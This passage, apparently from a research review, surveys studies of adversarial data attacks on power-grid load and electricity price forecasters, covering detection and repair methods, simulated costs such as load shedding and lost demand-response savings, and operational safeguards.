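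Most of INTARG's other scores are close to 0.18, the score a detector would get by flagging every step, so this detector was of little practical use against INTARG. It is less clear whether INTARG is much stealthier than the baseline. Their scores in Austin are close, and the comparison is valid only if both attacks disturb the same share of steps. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say they approximately matched the shares, but they also describe the baseline as attacking every step of the test data.

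INTARG mostly attacks when consumption is volatile, which is probably when genuine windows are most unusual. That could explain the false alarms. The experiment included only one detector, and one that analyzed the readings themselves might do better or worse.

### Evidence from outside the series

A real shift in load and a false offset can produce the same window of readings. To tell them apart, the operator needs data that the attacker has not altered, such as readings from neighbouring meters, the total measured on the feeder line that supplies them, the weather, or later readings.

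Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*, used neighbouring meters to repair false readings. They simulated a distribution network with 109 customers and trained an LSTM to forecast the total load an hour ahead from the meters' last 24 hours of readings and the temperature. The attacker controlled 10 to 50 percent of the meters and could change each of their readings by up to 20 percent.

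The method finds false readings by hiding a random part of the data and having an autoencoder rebuild it from the rest. It repeats this many times, flags meters whose readings often differ from the reconstruction, and replaces their readings. An adaptive version combines repairs at three levels of sensitivity. When recent forecasts have been poor, it gives more weight to the level whose last forecast was closest to the actual load. The table shows the MSE with 5 percent of the data hidden each time and 80 repetitions. Without an attack or repair, the MSE was 0.126.

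| Meters under attack | No repair | Fixed repair | Adaptive repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.173 | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| 20% | 0.311 | 0.143 | 0.149 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.232 | 0.188 |
| 40% | 0.921 | 0.523 | 0.301 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.862 | 0.500 |

Either repair removed about nine tenths of the added error when a fifth of the meters were under attack. With half of them under attack, the adaptive repair still removed about two thirds, but the forecast's MSE was four times as high as on clean data.

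How well the adaptive repair works depends a good deal on its settings. With 20 percent of the data hidden each time and 40 percent of meters under attack, its MSE ranged from 0.76 to 0.99 depending on the number of repetitions, and the worst result was higher than the 0.921 without any repair. The attacker seems not to have adapted to the random hiding, because the error without repair is nearly the same at every setting. An attack designed against the complete defence might do more damage.

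The adaptive version needs the actual total load after each hour. In a simulation, that figure is always available and correct. A utility could get it from a meter on the feeder, as long as the attacker does not also control that meter. A feeder total is a useful but limited check on individual customers, because false increases at some meters can cancel false decreases at others.

Repair can also erase a real change. If a factory opens and its consumption jumps while its neighbours' stays the same, its meter may look just like a compromised one. Zhou and colleagues note that sensitive settings cause harmful false alarms, but they don't report the error of repaired data when there is no attack, or any test with a real change.

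A different kind of check compares temperature with load, since each can be used to estimate the other. Sobhani (2017), in *A Load-Based Temperature Prediction Model for Anomaly Detection*, reversed the usual forecast by estimating temperature from load, a technique called backcasting. The regression uses the calendar and the load in the same hour and in the three hours before and after it. On unaltered data, its estimates were off by about 2.4 °F on average. The method flags a temperature if it differs from the estimate by more than the average difference plus one standard deviation.

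Sobhani altered 10 to 40 percent of the temperatures in two years of historical data, changing each by 5 to 40 percent, then trained a load forecaster once with the flagged readings and once without them. The last two columns give the forecaster's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a share of actual load, for the following year.

| Readings altered | Size of change | Altered readings missed | Good readings flagged | MAPE before removal | MAPE after removal |
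|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 6% | 6.07% | 6.06% |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 2% | 7.49% | 6.12% |
| 40% | 5% | 83% | 4% | 6.69% | 6.49% |
| 40% | 40% | 28% | under 1% | 10.63% | 8.24% |

The method found large errors easily but missed most small ones. A 5 percent change moves a temperature of 50 °F by 2.5 °F, which is about the estimate's normal error. When many readings were false, they raised the average error and its spread, which raised the threshold. The method then missed more of the false readings and flagged fewer good ones.

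Removing the flagged readings improved the load forecasts in all 32 combinations that Sobhani simulated. On real New England data to which he had added no errors, it improved them in only 32 of 56 pairings of a load zone with a weather station. He takes this as a sign that the original data were already good.

These experiments check historical training data, so the load three hours later is already on record. In live use, the check would have to wait three hours for that load. It can't test a temperature forecast, because the load for those hours doesn't exist yet. In *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues describe backcasting as a common defence, but they say it misses some malicious data, so they also train the forecaster on altered inputs.

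### Real shifts and attacks in the same test

Researchers usually measure a detector's false alarm rate on data from a period without major upheaval. Anand and Pappas's electricity data, for example, run from 2012 to 2014. In a lockdown the rate could be far higher. If the load in the CUSUM example fell by 15 percent, to 850 MW, the lower sum would grow by 100 MW an hour. It would trigger an alarm in the third hour and every hour after, until someone lowered the expected level. Lowering it would end the alarms whether the 850 MW was real or false.

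*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes the same dilemma for classifiers that keep learning from incoming data. A false change during a stable period can make such a model adapt when it should not. During a real change, false data can slow, exaggerate or misdirect the adaptation.

Shivran, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk Identification and Classification-Based Load Forecasting Tool for Pandemic Situations*, came closest to testing detection on both real and false changes. They used Delhi's electricity demand during the first two waves of COVID-19, when curfews and lockdowns caused real shifts. Because they had no data from actual attacks, they simulated six types, including brief pulses, ramps and scaling over a period.

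One detection tool first predicts the load, then raises an alarm if the forecast being checked differs from its prediction by more than a set tolerance. The best of five prediction methods flagged 241 of 287 tested instances, but this count does not show how many of the alarms were false. A second component names the type of attack or reports that there was none. It was right in 92.37 percent of 511 cases. It did worst on pulse attacks, mistaking some for normal load because they change only one value.

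The simulated attacks follow fixed templates and alter the finished forecast instead of the readings behind it. Some are also very large. The random attack can add as much as half of the highest forecast load. High accuracy on such attacks is little evidence that the tool could detect one that changes each reading by at most a few percent.

Their separate forecasting method also uses government orders and case numbers, and it lowers the forecast by up to 20 percent when a complete lockdown begins. Its average error over four days in May 2021 was 4.3 percent. As Shivran and colleagues describe it, the detector is trained only on load data and simulated attacks. Giving it the same orders might help it treat a drop in demand as normal on the day a curfew starts and flag the same drop on any other day.

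None of these experiments ran one detector on real shifts, false offsets and adversarial perturbations of the same size. Such a test would need a separate alarm rate for each, because a detector that flagged 90 percent of attacks would be of little use if it also flagged 90 percent of real shifts.

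## Simulated damage to operations, and the record from real systems

The harm from a wrong load forecast depends on whether the power stations already running can make up the difference between forecast and actual load, so the size of the forecast error is a poor measure of an attack's harm.

### Why equal errors have unequal costs

Suppose that a small grid has the following power stations, with invented costs:

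- a main plant that is always on and produces up to 900 MW at $30 per MWh
- two smaller plants of 100 MW each, which cost $50 per MWh plus $2,000 to start, and which the operator must book a day ahead
- a backup plant of 50 MW that can start at once and costs $200 per MWh

If these plants can't meet the load, the operator has to cut off some customers, which is called load shedding. Assume that this costs $5,000 for every MWh not supplied. The forecast is wrong by 100 MW in every row of this table:

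| Hour | Actual load (MW) | Forecast (MW) | What happens | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 600 | 500 or 700 | The main plant adjusts | $0 |
| Peak | 1,000 | 1,100 | The operator starts a plant that nobody needs | $2,000 |
| Peak | 1,000 | 900 | The backup plant runs and customers lose 50 MW | $253,000 |

With a correct forecast, the operator schedules one smaller plant for the peak, which costs $7,000 to start and run. The low forecast saves that $7,000, but the backup power costs $10,000 and the load shedding $250,000.

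An attack that lowers only the peak forecast adds about 4 MW to the day's mean absolute error. Shifting ten night-time forecasts by 100 MW adds about 42 MW to that error but does not raise operating costs.

Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021), in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*, measured the same effects on a standard test network with six generators and three batteries. They drew 10,000 day-ahead forecasts within 10 percent of the actual load, scheduled the generators for each one, and calculated the cost of correcting the schedule once the actual load was known. Underforecasting cost more than overforecasting by the same percentage, and it cost more in hour 19 than in hour 8. In the morning the load was fairly steady and the batteries still held plenty of energy, but from hour 15 the load rose and the grid had less to spare.

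Training a neural network to minimise this cost instead of the squared error raised its average error from 5.36 to 5.49 percent but cut the extra cost caused by forecast errors by 13.7 percent. After this training, its forecasts were slightly too high more often than too low.

The effect of a forecast error also depends on how much slack the system has. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) compares two ways of training forecasters for a small local grid with a battery. The less accurate forecasts led to lower costs, and the difference grew to €875 when the connection to the main grid could carry only 18 kW. With a stronger connection, the local grid could import more power to cover forecast errors, but with the 18 kW limit the same kind of error led to load shedding. In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence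 in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026), a 12 percent improvement in a measure of forecast accuracy changed the average operating cost by less than 0.1 percent.

These studies concern ordinary forecast errors, but they also limit what can be concluded from the attack results in earlier sections. A 10 percent rise in MSE can't be converted into money or lost supply without a model of the decisions that depend on the forecast.

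### False temperatures and load shedding

Chen and colleagues included such a model in 2019, in an early demonstration that altered weather data could disrupt grid operations. They used hourly load from Switzerland, usually between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, and a simplified grid of seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW. In their simulation, the operator used the forecast plus a reserve of 3 percent to choose which generators to run the next day. If those generators couldn't meet the actual load, the operator shed some of it.

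An attacker who could change each temperature by up to 4 °F raised the average error of three neural networks from between 1.5 and 1.7 percent to between 9 and 13 percent. In one of the two attacks, the attacker trained a substitute model on exactly the same data as the operator's model. That attack might have been weaker with a different dataset.

The damage depended on whether the attacker raised or lowered the forecast. When the attacker raised it, the operator started generators that the grid did not need. Small changes to the temperature input added little cost, but larger ones sometimes led to a completely different generator schedule. On some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000, or roughly a sixth to a fifth of a normal day's cost.

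The damage was worse when the attacker lowered the forecast. Over ten weeks of data, the two attacks caused load shedding on 27 and 31 percent of days. On 90 and 86 percent of days, the scheduled generators could not increase their output as fast as the load rose. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the generators fell behind with unaltered temperatures, so the attacks may not have caused all of these cases.

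In one example, the false forecast kept a 1,500 MW generator switched off, and the actual load exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. A 3 percent reserve on this grid is less than 300 MW, so it could cover only a small part of the gap.

Later that year, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, added power lines with limited capacity and separate forecasts for different places on the grid. They simulated 122 days on a test network with 14 connection points, or buses. Clean forecasts led to no load shedding. The strongest attack, which used knowledge of the network and could change temperatures by 5 °F, caused load shedding on more than 100 days. Altering the forecast for one location caused it on more than 40. Attacks on randomly chosen locations also caused load shedding, but less often.

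This grid had more than 1.5 times the generating capacity needed for the highest load of the year, but the false forecasts still caused harm by leaving generators off or in the wrong places. The follow-up also includes a 118-bus network, where false forecasts at a few locations overloaded lines and led to load shedding elsewhere. This example covers a single day, so it shows that the damage can spread but not how often it would.

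In both studies, the operator chose which generators to run a day ahead and could not start more when the load was higher than expected. A real operator with fast-starting plants, imports or a newer forecast might avoid much of the load shedding, at some cost. The percentages therefore describe these simulated grids and are not estimates of the risk to Switzerland.

### When a larger forecast error does less harm

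Large electricity users also rely on forecasts. Some factories save money through demand response, which means using more power in the hours when they expect it to be cheap. In July 2026, Kortmann and Cramer studied attacks on this practice in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* Their neural network forecasts the next day's 24 hourly prices in Germany from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of load, wind and solar power. An optimisation program then finds the cheapest production schedule that meets the day's target.

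One study compared an untargeted attack with a targeted one, assuming in both cases that the attacker had full knowledge of the price model. The targeted attack, called the mirror attack, tried to flip the daily price pattern around its average so that expensive hours would look cheap. The untargeted attack changed the price forecast two to three times as much, but the mirror attack did more economic harm.

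For example, suppose a factory has to buy 10 MWh in one of three hours, when the price will be €40, €60 and €80 per MWh respectively. With a correct forecast, it buys in the first hour, for €400.

| Price forecast (€ per MWh) | Average error (€) | Hour chosen | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 80 | 0 | First | €400 |
| 90, 110, 130 | 50 | First | €400 |
| 80, 60, 40 | 27 | Third | €800 |

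Adding €50 to every price raises the expected bill equally for every hour, so the first hour still looks cheapest. The mirrored forecast has a smaller average error, but it leads the factory to pick the most expensive hour.

The untargeted attack in the experiment often moved the whole price profile up or down. Even at the highest attack rate, 0.5, the factories in Kortmann and Cramer's general model kept more than 70 percent of their savings under this attack. The mirror attack at the same rate eliminated the savings of the most flexible factories.

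Kortmann and Cramer also modelled four industrial processes that use electricity to drive chemical reactions. These are the results of the mirror attack for November 2024:

| Process | Saving from demand response | Lost at attack rate 0.1 | Lost at attack rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
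| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At a rate of 0.1, the highest that Kortmann and Cramer thought could escape notice, each process kept more than 90 percent of its saving. At 0.5, the aluminium plant would have paid less by ignoring prices and running at constant output.

With the most flexible version of the general model, demand response still saved money in summer under the strongest mirror attack, but in winter the savings fell to around zero. Solar power strongly shapes summer prices, and that pattern was hard to reverse with the attack. A perturbation designed around the factory's own scheduling problem might do more damage than the simple mirror.

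The most harmful perturbation depends on the decision made from the forecast as well as on the forecasting model. Shifting an entire load forecast down leaves a grid operator with too few generators, whereas the factory's schedule stays the same if its entire price forecast shifts up or down.

### Restoring power after a blackout

Even a very small load error can matter if the system has almost no room to adjust. After a blackout, operators reconnect customers in stages because generators can only take on a limited amount of load at once. In October 2025, Chao, Ma and Zhang simulated this process in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*. They used a modified version of a standard 123-bus local network, which the restoration plan divided into four self-contained parts called microgrids.

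The attacker altered selected weather readings from the previous 72 hours, which changed the load forecasts at seven buses. The researchers then made a restoration plan from the false forecasts and checked whether it would work with the actual loads.

| Microgrid | Smallest number of altered readings that caused failure | Stage that failed | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | None | 0% |
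| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

Under attack, the plan still reconnected customers in the same order, but it failed because the generators could not follow it. Most had to keep to their planned output, so the few adjustable ones had to cover any difference between forecast and actual load. These could use their full capacity in the first stage, but after that their output could change only at a limited rate.

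Microgrid 4 shows the effect of that limit. In the first stage, the plan was based on a load of 648 kW and the actual load was 669 kW. The generators could cover this 3 percent gap. In the second stage, the plan was based on a load of 2,822 kW and the actual load was 2,844 kW. The plan failed even though the gap was almost the same size in kilowatts and less than 1 percent of the load.

Such a small gap also makes it harder to attribute the failure to the attack. The researchers assumed that the forecasts were accurate apart from the perturbation, but real forecasts are less accurate than that. Even the models of Chen and colleagues, which forecast the load of a whole country, were off by at least 1.5 percent on clean data. A restoration plan that fails when the load is less than 1 percent too high might fail without an attack. Running the same test with ordinary forecast errors would show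 how much the attack adds.

The researchers also compared their attack with PGD using an index that divides the share of load left without power by the number of altered readings. For microgrid 4, the index was 0.203 for their attack and 0.012 for PGD. They searched for the smallest number of altered readings for their own attack but fixed the number at 72 for PGD, so the index exaggerates the difference. PGD left 86 percent of microgrid 4's load without power, slightly more than their attack did.

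They recommend keeping more reserves and planning for uncertain loads. For example, they suggest having the fixed-output generators supply more of the load in the early stages, so that the adjustable ones have more room later.

### Safeguards that simulations often omit

More reserve could prevent the worst outcome in the small grid at the start of this section. With a 100 MW backup plant instead of a 50 MW one, the low peak forecast would cost an extra $13,000 rather than $253,000, and no customer would lose power. But the operator would have to pay for the extra capacity every day.

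A smaller reserve can leave less demand unmet if the schedule also relies less on risky renewable output. *Cost Attribution And Risk-Averse Unit Commitment In Power Grids Using Integrated Gradient* (2024) simulates a year on a grid with uncertain renewable power. With a 5 percent reserve and such a schedule, 1,525 MWh of demand went unmet, about a quarter of the amount with a 30 percent reserve. The simulation included no attacks, and an attacker who knew the new scheduling rule might look for a way around it.

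Another option is to forecast too high on purpose. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, warn that this can create "fake safety". In their tests on California data, training a load forecasting model to avoid large shortfalls could raise its average excess from 109 to 1,862 MW. The forecasts fell short less often mainly because they were higher all the time. Hong and Lee therefore limit how far training may inflate the forecast. They also propose reporting the reserve needed to cover 99.5 percent of past under-forecasts. An operator could calculate this reserve with and without a simulated attack.

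Operator review could also help. An experienced operator who saw the load forecast might notice the error, even if the altered temperatures looked similar enough to the originals to escape inspection, as Chen and colleagues argue. With temperature changes of 5 °F, the forecast was sometimes wrong by more than 1,200 MW on a grid with a load of at most 9,500 MW. According to *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026), operators in California may deliberately adjust load forecasts, for example to have more generation ready for a steep rise in demand. Such an adjustment could also offset a false low forecast, even if the operator never suspected an attack.

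Some operators also run several forecasting models, as PJM does. If an attack lowers one model's forecast to 900 MW while two others still forecast 1,000 MW, the median is still 1,000 MW. Taking the median works only if the attack doesn't change most of the forecasts at once. If all three models use temperatures from the same source, one set of false values could lower all three forecasts.

The two studies led by Chen and the restoration study did not simulate an operator who questions the forecast or compares it with a second one. These checks would probably reduce the damage, but by an unknown amount.

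### Evidence from systems in operation

All the damage described in this section was simulated. The loads, prices and temperatures were often real, but no operator used the false forecasts to schedule a real power station. *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability of Deep Learning Based Power Grid Load Forecasters* (Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for simulating attacks. The tool connects software for building neural networks to a simulator of local electricity grids, so that researchers can test how hidden attacks affect a forecaster.

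These studies therefore provide no confirmed case of an attack on a load forecaster in use. They don't rule one out either, because they were designed to test what an attack could do, not to survey incidents. Establishing whether one has occurred would take a systematic search of security reports, regulators' records and operators' own investigations.

Even a thorough search could miss cases. An attack that adds 2 percent to a forecast error may look like an ordinary bad day, and an operator who finds the cause may not publish it. Large errors can also occur without an attack, as they did in forecasts made during the 2020 lockdowns. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need to compare the data the forecaster received with a trustworthy copy from the original source, find a difference that an intruder caused, and show that it changed the forecast. That comparison would be impossible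 if the operator kept only the altered version.
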